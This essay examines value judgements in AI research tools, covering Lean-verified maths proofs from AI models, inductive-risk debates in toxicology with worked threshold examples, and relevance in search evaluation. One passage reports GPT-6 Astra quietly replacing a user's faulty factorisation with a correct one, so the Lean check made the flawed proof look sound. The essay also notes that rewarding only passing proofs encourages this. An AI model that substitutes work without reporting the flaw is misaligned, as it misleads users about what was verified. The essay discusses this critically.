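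The answer to the seventh, number 741, depended on the meaning of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it, as N grows. For the even numbers this share approaches one half, but for the numbers that begin with the digit 1 it keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. It is 11 out of 99 (11 per cent) at N = 99, for example, and 111 out of 199 (56 per cent) at N = 199. Mathematicians call the higher limit the upper density and the lower one the lower density, and say that such a set has no exact density. The system disproved part of problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density. Nobody has settled the version with lower density, though Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved.

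Choosing between readings doesn't always require a value judgement. A letter in which Erdős explained what he meant by density would settle the matter as a historical fact. Without one, someone can write all three versions in Lean and let a system attempt each. A value judgement becomes necessary when someone has to choose one version to represent the problem, or decide whether two answers out of three are enough to call it solved. When Bloom prepared the Epoch benchmark, some problems had several candidate versions, and he picked the one he thought best captured the problem's "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

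That is a judgement about what mathematicians would most like to know, so the value behind it is epistemic rather than moral. It still affects the headline. The kernel accepted the proofs of all nine results, but a journalist could report that AI had settled nine statements, solved five problems or solved four.

### Which proof does the certificate cover?

Even when the formal statement is faithful, people can misread what Lean has verified. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a paper that claimed to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI answered that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time, and released a Lean proof with the paper.

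Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the written proof does not match the Lean code. One step in the written proof bounds the result of an operation using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it establishes less. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the code gives no guarantee about the written argument.

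A small example from the same paper shows how this can happen. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel accepted it, and a user who looked only at the verdict would have believed that the faulty proof was sound. If developers reward a system only for a Lean proof that passes, they encourage it to replace a broken argument rather than report it.

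According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. It hardly matters if the only question is whether the theorem is true, but it matters a good deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, the company published about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may count different things.

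Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and also revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. The kernel catches this kind of mistake. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

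Outsiders cannot yet check a later claim from OpenAI. On 26 October the company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, decides what to do with it.

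### Which axioms and which logic?

The kernel checks a proof relative to a set of axioms, and someone has to decide which axioms to allow. Epoch's Erdős benchmark permits Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection without giving a rule for doing so. Lean uses choice to derive the law of excluded middle, which states that every statement either holds or does not.

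Constructive mathematicians refuse to rely on excluded middle in general, because they want a proof that something exists to produce an example of it. A proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational shows the problem. Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, it is an example. If x is irrational, then x raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals √2 raised to the power 2, which is 2. The proof relies on excluded middle for the claim that x is either rational or irrational, and it doesn't show which of the two numbers is the example.

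Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, and the two camps can agree on every verdict that includes this list. For example, both will accept that the argument above is valid if one allows excluded middle. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks proof checking is free of values, because the disputed principle of logic becomes a stated assumption of the result.

Someone still has to choose which label earns a reward, though the choice isn't always a value judgement. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected excluded middle because of his view of what mathematical existence means, a philosophical claim that could be true or false. An engineer may reject it because a constructive proof provides a method for computing the answer, and that preference depends on what the engineer needs.

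Similar needs can arise within ordinary mathematics. Erdős's problem number 1 concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. He asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that it need not be, because for any fraction, however small, the largest number in some sets falls below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof fully answers Erdős's yes-or-no question, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that it gives no information about how large n has to be. For example, a reader who wanted a set whose largest number is below one hundredth of 2ⁿ would not learn from the proof how many numbers to use. Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would probably supply this information.

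An extra axiom can also make a famous open problem easy to prove. Vaught's conjecture, in its usual form, is that a given set of axioms is satisfied by either countably many essentially different countable structures or as many as there are real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that no size lies between those two, so Vaught's conjecture follows immediately from it. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, rejected the available formal version of Vaught's conjecture because of this short proof. The proof would be valid, but logicians would not learn from it what they want to know about the structures.

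### Must a proof explain?

A correct proof may not help its readers understand why the theorem holds. In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians should be judged by how far they advance human understanding of mathematics. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought these mathematicians hardly doubted the result but also wanted to understand why it was true.

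Early in his career, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than he explained them. Outsiders found his papers hard to follow, and within a few years most other mathematicians had left the field, although he believed that plenty of interesting work remained. In a later remark, which a commenter quotes in the Hacker News thread *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, he said that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

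That thread discusses the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 conference in the Netherlands and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. The *Leiden Declaration* describes proof as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why a conclusion is true. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in any proof that an automated tool produces. It also warns that formal proofs can mislead, because the concepts in the code may differ from those in people's heads.

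OpenAI's October release suggests that results can be certain without being understood, and on a large scale. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The quality varies, however. According to Infobae, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the manuscripts he looked at gave better credit to other authors.

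Many uses of mathematics require only that a theorem be true. A programmer who uses a theorem to show that an encryption scheme is secure hardly needs to know why it holds. Mathematicians often cite deep results whose proofs they have never followed, as the 18-page paper on unit distances did. A million-line Lean proof is enough for such purposes, and it is better than a readable proof with a hidden gap.

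Understanding is usually regarded as an epistemic value, but it is much harder to specify than correctness. A proof that enlightens a number theorist may mean nothing to a geometer. One could test how well a proof conveys understanding by giving it to ten mathematicians and counting how many can then prove a related theorem, but the result would depend on which ten were chosen.

The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, used human referees instead. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, without knowing where they came from, and judged their novelty, presentation and citations as well as their correctness. They could ask for revisions where Lean would have rejected a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these judgements are subjective, and that people have to repeat the work for every new system.

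Even counting distinct proofs takes judgement. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's problem 74 six times in repeated attempts. After a brief look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments, but they consider the question of when two proofs are really the same subtle and subjective.

### Is the theorem worth having?

Lean verifies that 7,919 + 1 = 7,920 as readily as a solution to a famous problem. Ranking problems requires a purpose, which the people who build a mathematical benchmark have to supply. Epoch is unusually open about this in its Erdős set. Bloom chose the problems from 652 that were unsolved in August 2026, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. In *FrontierMath Erdős* he calls the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems concern Sidon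 sets, in which all sums of two members are different, because Erdős and Bloom both like them.

The final list had 68 conjectures, and the scoring gives each the same weight. Three of them concern how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, provided the usual axioms determine it, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. An AI system that proved the answer to be 5 could then disprove the other two conjectures and gain three points. It would gain only one point for solving problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem.

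The budget also affects the score. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. Astra also disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out because the attempt turned out to have cost $405 once OpenAI published its prices. The limit makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't affect whether the disproof is correct. With larger budgets, and more than $220,000 of computing in total, Astra resolved five.

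Progress since then has been quick. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Lean also can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that he had missed. This literature search was still useful to him.

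For the October release, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Specialists may judge differently. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and found seven relevant, Infobae reports. Lean had verified one of the thirty. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had also generated some of the problems, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

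The *Leiden Declaration* also warns that mathematicians may come to prefer questions because machines can handle them rather than because experts think they are deep. The rules of the Erdős benchmark give this concern some support. A problem can enter only if someone can state it with Mathlib's definitions or a few short additions, and a proof that one conjecture implies another famous one earns nothing, although mathematicians often value such results highly. If companies direct their computing towards problems that fit these rules, fields with few definitions in Mathlib could receive less attention, however important their questions are.

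## How much evidence is enough to accept an answer

Lean's kernel doesn't accept proofs that are only probably valid. Toxicologists, however, nearly always have to accept conclusions that are only probably true, because no number of tests on rats or cell cultures can prove that a solvent won't harm people. Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough. Critics of the value-free ideal have focused mainly on this decision because it belongs to the part of research that the ideal covers.

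### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its classic form in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgements. He thought the usual objections to value-free science were weak. Critics could point out that scientists choose their problems and have biases, but a defender could reply that the choice happens before the science starts and that good scientists try to keep their biases out.

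His first premise is that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. He adds that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. His last premise is that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of bad. If these premises are right, scientists make ethical judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis.

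In Rudner's factory examples, we would need very strong evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much weaker evidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He thought the evidence needed varies in the same way in science generally, and wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

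A researcher who runs a statistical test has to decide explicitly how much evidence is enough, by picking a significance level. At the common level of 5 per cent, a compound with no effect will still test positive one time in 20. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

At the customary 5 per cent level, the share of reported effects that are false can be much higher than 5 per cent. Suppose a tool tests 1,000 compounds, of which 100 are harmful, and detects 80 of those. It will also flag about 5 per cent of the 900 harmless ones, or 45. So about 45 of the 125 flagged compounds, or 36 per cent, are harmless. A laboratory that adopts the customary level accepts this error rate, even if nobody there has calculated it.

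### Where the threshold comes from

We can calculate the right threshold if we know how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, a the loss from accepting it if it is false, and b the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions have zero loss.

Accepting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is a(1 − p). Rejecting goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is bp. Accepting is better when a(1 − p) < bp, which rearranges to:

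p > a/(a + b)

If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the probability threshold for accepting an answer is 1/2. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/10. Only the ratio matters, so someone has to compare the two errors but doesn't have to put an absolute value on a human life.

Suppose the water company asks a tool for the probability that each of 100 compounds is harmless at its concentration in the river. The tool's probabilities are calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70 per cent of the compounds it gives a probability of 0.7 are harmless. It gives 20 compounds a probability of 0.95, 30 a probability of 0.7 and 50 a probability of 0.2.

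With a threshold of 0.5, the company accepts the top two groups as harmless. It can expect 1 harmful compound among the 20 in the top group and 9 among the 30 in the middle group, for a total of 10 false acceptances. It also misses 10 harmless compounds by rejecting the bottom group. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts only the top group. False acceptances fall to 1, but misses rise to 31 because it also rejects 21 harmless compounds from the middle group.

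| Threshold | Compounds accepted | False acceptances | Misses | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a false acceptance costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 31 | 32 | 40 |

The lower threshold is better if a false acceptance is as bad as a miss, and the higher one is better if a false acceptance is nine times as bad. The two are equally good when it is 7/3 times as bad. The tool's evidence and probabilities are the same in all three cases. An engineer who thinks a needless filter is as bad as a poisoned river should therefore treat the middle 30 compounds differently from a parent who thinks the filter is far less bad, and no further fact about those compounds will show which of them is right about how bad each error is.

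### Can scientists just report the probability?

The obvious reply is that scientists should report the 0.7 and let other people decide what to do about it. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used Rudner's own premise to defend this view. If accepting a hypothesis requires weighing the consequences of error, he argued, then scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they cannot know what those consequences will be.

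Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose wrongly accepting the batch as safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it for the child, but only four times as bad for the monkey. Then the doctor should use the batch only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.99, while the vet needs only 0.8. If the probability is 0.95, the doctor should refuse the batch and the vet should use it, so a scientist who gives both of them a single verdict will mislead one of them. Using the strictest threshold for everyone doesn't help, since the vet would then reject a batch worth using. The problem is worse for a scientific law, which people may use in thousands of decisions nobody has thought of yet.

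Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists only report probabilities. He answered that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.7 has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability is 0.7. This second hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

Jeffrey replied that it isn't the scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. A person can be 70 per cent confident of something without first accepting a statement about their own confidence. But he conceded that Rudner's objection was among the strongest against his view, that there was no satisfactory theory of how to assign the probabilities, and that his account doesn't match how science is actually practised. Physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

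Part of Rudner's answer is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty about a probability doesn't by itself force a further decision to accept something. Suppose a tool rates 0.6 and 0.8 as equally likely to be the right probability. The overall probability is then 0.7, and someone who has to act now can put that number into the formula. The uncertainty does matter if there is time to gather more evidence.

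The harder problem is how the tool arrives at 0.7. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, point out that an analyst has to choose which data to count as evidence, which models to run and how precise a probability to state. The data from the earlier rat experiment fitted both a straight line, which predicts one extra tumour per thousand rats at 1 milligram, and a curve, which predicts none. A tool that gives the two models equal weight will report a 0.5 probability of extra tumours at that dose. If its designer left out the straight line because the curve seemed more realistic, it will report a probability near zero. The reported number can mislead readers whatever threshold they apply.

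### Judgements inside the data

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research, including the classification of data. Her best-known case involves slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Expert pathologists examined the same slides three times over about a decade and counted different numbers of tumours. Some growths were borderline, and pathologists risked overstating the danger of dioxin if they called these tumours and understating it if they called them benign.

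These small decisions can add up. Suppose 50 rats drink water containing the solvent and 50 drink clean water. In the exposed group, 10 rats have clear tumours and 10 have borderline growths. In the clean-water group, 5 have clear tumours and 2 have borderline growths. Exposure raises the tumour rate from 10 to 20 per cent if the pathologist counts only clear tumours, and from 14 to 40 per cent if borderline growths count too. A tool that receives only the final counts can't undo the pathologist's decision, however carefully it reports probabilities afterwards.

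Douglas's argument also has a different basis from Rudner's. In *For Values in Science*, Brown presents a reconstruction he wrote with Jacob Stegenga, building on work by Joyce Havstad. It starts from the claim that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else. Everyone is responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, so scientists should consider these consequences when they make uncertain choices. If the consequences include cancer or lost jobs, scientists have to weigh non-epistemic harms. The argument doesn't apply where an error has no foreseeable effects of this kind, as may often be the case in cosmology. Brown thinks a defender of the value-free ideal can plausibly attack only the step from considering those harms to letting them influence the science itself.

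A defender could attack it by extending Jeffrey's proposal to the slides. The pathologist could give each borderline growth a 0.5 probability of being a tumour, instead of classifying it, and carry that probability through the calculation. The expected rates would then be 12 and 30 per cent. Havstad and Brown object that research involves too many such decisions, of too many kinds, for scientists to pass them all on. This objection is weaker for a program, which can carry a million uncertain labels through a calculation. But the program can do this only for choices that someone has listed and assigned probabilities to, which excludes any choice that nobody noticed, such as the decision to look at livers and not kidneys.

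The harms can also differ from step to step. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen argues that critics have never refuted Jeffrey, and treats the risks at earlier stages as adding up to the total risk of the final hypothesis. Brown replies that uncertainties add up in this way but harms do not. For example, repeating a test may kill 50 more rats. This harm is unrelated to whether the solvent later poisons anyone, and the final probability does not reflect it.

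### How far can hedging go?

Gregor Betz, in a 2013 defence of the value-free ideal, proposed that scientists hedge their claims until no reasonable doubt is left. They could report a range of probabilities, say only that they can't rule something out, or state a conditional finding. For example, a toxicologist might report that exposure raises the tumour rate by 26 percentage points if borderline growths count as tumours and by 10 if they don't. Both statements are true whichever way one classifies the growths. Betz thinks suitably hedged claims can be as certain as the claim that coal burns, which people can accept without weighing the consequences of being wrong.

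Betz's motive is political. People and governments rely on science to decide how to act, and he worries that scientists who build their own moral views into their findings make part of that decision for them. A conditional finding lets each reader make their own moral judgement.

The main objection is that hedged claims are less useful. A report that the solvent causes between zero and one extra cancer per hundred people is almost certainly right, but the company can't do much with it. Brown cites Kevin Elliott's principle that scientists should not pass the buck by withholding a judgement that others need and their expertise equips them to make. Choosing how much certainty to give up for a more useful answer also has moral consequences. If a village is drinking the water, an uninformative report may do more harm than one that is slightly more likely to be wrong.

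The number of conditional findings also grows quickly with the number of choices. An analysis with ten choices of two options each has 1,024 combinations, each with its own result. An AI research tool could compute them all overnight, but nobody will read 1,024 results, so someone has to pick the few that go into the summary.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, focuses on the form in which scientists must report results to policy makers. Suppose an agency wants each risk labelled low, medium or high. A toxicologist who estimates a probability of 0.34 must choose between low and medium, and an error in one direction may be worse than an error in the other. Hedging helps most when readers can understand the detail and have time to use it. A regulator's technical staff may be able to do this, but a family deciding whether to drink the tap water is not.

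### Accepting a claim without acting on it

In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), first published in 1960, Isaac Levi agrees with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but argues that this does not require moral judgements. He distinguishes accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. A person can accept that a star is four billion years old without having any practical aim for which the star's age matters.

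In *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Audi (1982) applies the distinction to Rudner's drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug isn't toxic, plan further tests and still refuse to support its general use, because accepting the hypothesis and releasing the drug are separate decisions. In an emergency with no alternative, the same scientist might take the drug. The two situations differ only in the consequences of acting on the hypothesis.

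Levi grants that acceptance requires a minimum probability but denies that the investigator's own values must set it. He argues that scientists commit themselves to shared rules of inference and may then need no further value judgement in a particular case. Audi similarly objects that Rudner never showed that scientists do more than apply a standard they had already adopted, quite possibly on epistemic grounds.

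But a field still has to choose between 0.95 and 0.99 as its standard. In later work, Levi treated this choice as a trade-off between two epistemic aims, gaining information and avoiding error. His view is coherent, and it fits a question about the age of a star quite well. It fits toxicology less well, because toxicologists know that regulators will use their results, and Douglas would hold them responsible for the consequences even if they considered only those two aims when setting their standard.

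Any fixed probability threshold also leads to an awkward result. Audi describes a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and a rule to accept any claim with a probability of at least 0.999. Under this rule, you would accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, although you know that one will win. Similarly, if a tool accepts thousands of claims a day, each claim may be well supported, but the whole list almost certainly contains errors. Someone who uses a single claim and someone who needs the whole list to be correct therefore need different standards.

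Stephen John defends fixed standards for a different reason. In a 2015 paper about neonicotinoids, pesticides that may harm bees, he argued that scientists who address the public cannot adjust their standard to each listener. The audience includes farmers, beekeepers and pesticide makers, who weigh the errors differently and can't check the research themselves. If scientists demanded more or less evidence according to their own values, a farmer would not know how much evidence was behind an announcement. If the standard is fixed and high, people with almost any values can rely on what scientists announce. John's reasons for this standard are partly moral and political, so his view uses values to choose the standard but keeps them out of individual announcements.

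A high standard of evidence leaves many questions unanswered. If the water company's tool classified a compound only when the probability was 0.9 or more, it would classify 20 compounds as harmless and none as harmful, because the 50 most suspicious compounds each have only a 0.8 probability of being harmful. The other 80 would remain unclassified, although about 49 of them are harmful. John's view allows a regulator to act on weaker evidence than scientists need for a public announcement, but the regulator can do this only if it has access to that evidence.

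Moral concern can also raise standards. Hoyningen-Huene (2023) argues in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* that inductive risk doesn't threaten objectivity, because it never lowers the threshold that science itself requires. This is true of the drug, where fear of killing someone makes scientists demand more evidence. But the formula can give a very low threshold. If the hypothesis is that the solvent is toxic, and missing a poison is nine times as bad as a false alarm, we should accept it at any probability above 0.1. Hoyningen-Huene's conclusion holds only if science keeps a minimum standard that moral concern can raise but not lower. A regulator would then have to ban the solvent without claiming that science had shown it to be toxic.

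### What a perfect scientist would do

Rudner meant his argument to apply to a perfect scientist, so Dressel describes one in *Inductive risk*. This scientist knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias, updates probabilities as the evidence requires and puts the progress of science ahead of other aims. When deciding whether to use a model or accept a result, they compare the expected value of each option, including the value of being right. Dressel's threshold has the form a/(a + b), where a is how much better it is to avoid an error than to make it, and b is how much better it is to find a truth than to miss it.

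Dressel then gives scientific stakes a weight T, between 0 and 1, and all other stakes a weight of 1 − T. Under the value-free ideal, T is 1. Suppose that for science a false acceptance and a miss each carry a loss of 1, while for society a false acceptance carries a loss of 9 and a miss a loss of 1. With T at 1, the threshold is 0.5. With T at 0.5, the weighted loss is 5 for a false acceptance (a) and 1 for a miss (b), so the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. A compound with a 0.7 probability of being harmless would be accepted as harmless at the first threshold but not at the second.

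Since T can be 1, Dressel concludes that the perfect scientist does not have to use moral values. Whether the scientist should use them depends on the case. If the probability is exactly 0.5 in this example, accepting and rejecting are equally good for science, so ignoring the social costs would be pointless and blameworthy. The social costs should break the tie, so the scientist should reject. At 0.7, accepting is clearly better for science, and a scientist who puts science first should accept. Dressel argues that near-ties are common because the evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 0.45 to 0.55.

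Much of this follows from how Dressel defines a perfect scientist, since someone who puts scientific progress first will do so at 0.7. Douglas would object that a scientist with this priority is irresponsible, not perfect. Dressel allows that real scientists may sometimes let a grave moral concern override a scientific preference, but wants them to present this openly as an ethical decision. He also wants academies or research associations, rather than individual scientists, to set the weight.

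Dressel also shows how the formula can turn into wishful thinking. If a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.99, and the company will reject all 100 compounds although half of them are harmless. With a more extreme ratio, no realistic amount of evidence would lead it to accept one. And if a false belief does good, as a belief in a placebo may, avoiding the error has a negative value, and under the formula the fact that a claim is probably false can become a reason to accept it. That may be a sensible way to decide what to tell a patient, but it is unsuitable for judging whether a claim is true.

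Menon and Stegenga think scientists should pursue the value-free ideal even if nobody can fully attain it, much as a hospital should try to eliminate infections even though it will never eliminate them all. In practice, the pathologist can read the slides without knowing which rats drank the solvent, and the laboratory can fix its threshold before it sees the data, so that nobody adjusts it to get the answer they want.

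Opponents of the ideal can welcome both measures. Brown objects that the ideal is undesirable as well as unattainable. If scientists ought to consider the harm their errors may do, then the closer they come to the ideal, the more they neglect that duty. Hiding the rats' treatment from the pathologist prevents one kind of bias, but the pathologist still has to decide how abnormal a growth must look before it counts as a tumour.

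### Setting the threshold for a tool

An AI research tool needs a threshold whenever its output is more definite than its evidence. Such outputs include a yes-or-no label, a plain sentence such as "this compound is harmless", and an automatic decision to discard a sample or order another test. Question-answering tests that penalize wrong answers also encourage a model to adopt a threshold. A ranked list doesn't need one until someone cuts it off. If the company can afford to test only the 50 most suspicious compounds, its budget sets the threshold, and about 10 harmful compounds will go untested.

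Developers often set thresholds without meaning to. Many classification programs output "yes" at any probability above 0.5, which is correct only if a false "yes" and a false "no" are equally bad. Letting users choose the threshold is better when they bear the consequences of an error, as when a chemist may waste an afternoon on a failed reaction. But the water company pays for the filter, while people downstream bear the harm if the tool wrongly classifies a compound as harmless, so the company has a reason to choose a low threshold for "harmless".

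For cases like this, Hicks and colleagues suggest taking the values from the public, for instance through elected representatives or an environmental agency's legal duty to protect health. Dressel considers involving the people affected before scientists make the judgement. This gives those people more say than publishing the judgement afterwards, but it is slow and expensive. Dressel suggests doing it intensively for studies closely tied to public decisions and using general guidelines elsewhere. Similarly, a tool could use a regulator's threshold for questions about drinking water and the user's own threshold when only an afternoon in the laboratory is at stake. If it printed the probability next to every verdict, a reader with different values could apply another threshold.

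A tool that reports only probabilities doesn't need a final threshold for accepting an answer, but its designers still have to choose the data, the models and the hypotheses it considers. They have to make these choices even if they train it to output accurate probabilities. They must also decide which groups of compounds to check its calibration on. Suppose the 30 compounds that the tool gives a 0.7 probability of being harmless are 15 pesticides and 15 solvents, and that 9 of the pesticides and 12 of the solvents are harmless. The tool is calibrated for the 30 as a whole, since 21 are harmless. But it makes the pesticides look safer than they are, and nobody will notice without checking them separately.

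Calibration alone also doesn't make probabilities informative. About half of the 100 compounds are harmless, so a tool that gave each one a probability of 0.5 would be calibrated too. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the company could expect 50 errors with this tool instead of 20, whatever it decided about each compound. To make the probabilities more informative, developers need data that distinguish harmless compounds from harmful ones, and collecting them takes money and often kills animals. A compound's probability may stay near 0.5 for years because nobody has paid to test anything like it.

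## Fact retrieval: relevance, when to answer, and evaluative terms

Researchers spend much of their time looking up what others have already found out. If a chemist asks an AI research tool for the boiling point of the solvent toluene at normal atmospheric pressure, the tool can find the figure in a handbook and answer "about 111 °C". This seems to require no value judgement.

The boiling point of water at a given pressure raises few disputes about values, partly because chemists agree on what the terms mean. The pressure has to be stated because water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest. People who disagree about much else also accept the same handbook. Little usually depends on the answer, so nobody has much reason to argue about how sure the tool should be before it answers. Dates are similar. The October Revolution began on 25 October 1917 by the calendar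 Russia then used and on 7 November by the modern one. A tool has to pick a calendar or give both dates, but this is a choice between conventions and favours nobody.

Many factual questions are less straightforward. A tool may find a hundred documents but no handbook that settles the question, and must then judge which documents are relevant. A wrong answer may hurt someone, so the choice of when to decline to answer is important. The question may also contain a word such as "safe" or "poverty", whose meaning depends partly on what people value.

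### Which documents are relevant?

A search system takes a query and returns a list of documents. Researchers compare systems using a test collection, which is a fixed set of documents and queries with a record of which documents human assessors judged relevant to each query. Two common measures are precision, the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant documents that the system returns.

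Suppose a collection contains 40 documents relevant to the water company's query about the health effects of its solvent. One system returns 10 documents, of which 9 are relevant, so its precision is 90 per cent and its recall 22.5 per cent. Another returns 100 documents, of which 36 are relevant, so its precision is 36 per cent and its recall 90 per cent. A journalist with an hour to spare will prefer the first system, while a toxicologist worried about missing the one study that found tumours will prefer the second. Whoever picks the measure has to decide whether wasted reading is worse than a missed study.

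Assessors also disagree about relevance. One may include a study of factory workers who breathed the solvent's vapour, while another leaves it out because the company is worried about drinking water. Both may understand the study. Often they are guessing what the searcher wants, and the searcher could tell them. But some searchers have no firm view, and then the assessor has to decide how useful a document must be to be worth the searcher's time.

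Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, pointed out that researchers knew relevance assessments varied widely but had hardly studied how this affected the scores of search systems. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, studied this effect at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using test collections from its TREC workshops on search. When she ranked the same systems using different sets of relevance judgements, the rankings correlated very highly even though the judgements differed substantially.

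An invented example shows how this can happen. For one query, the first assessor marks 20 documents as relevant and the second marks 12. Ten documents are on both lists, fewer than half of the 22 that at least one assessor chose. A good system finds 15 of the first assessor's documents and 8 of the second's, or 75 and 67 per cent. A weaker system finds 10 and 5, or 50 and 42 per cent. Each system's score depends on the assessor, but the good system scores higher with both.

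This supports the view that a task can involve judgement and still have an objective result. Someone who wants to know which system is better will get nearly the same answer from either assessor. The reasoning works only if the assessors' differences don't favour a particular system. If one group of assessors accepted only peer-reviewed studies and another also valued residents' reports of illness, a system that is good at finding local newspaper stories could rank last with the first group and first with the second. A stable ranking of systems also does little to help a person with a single query, who will read whatever is at the top of one list.

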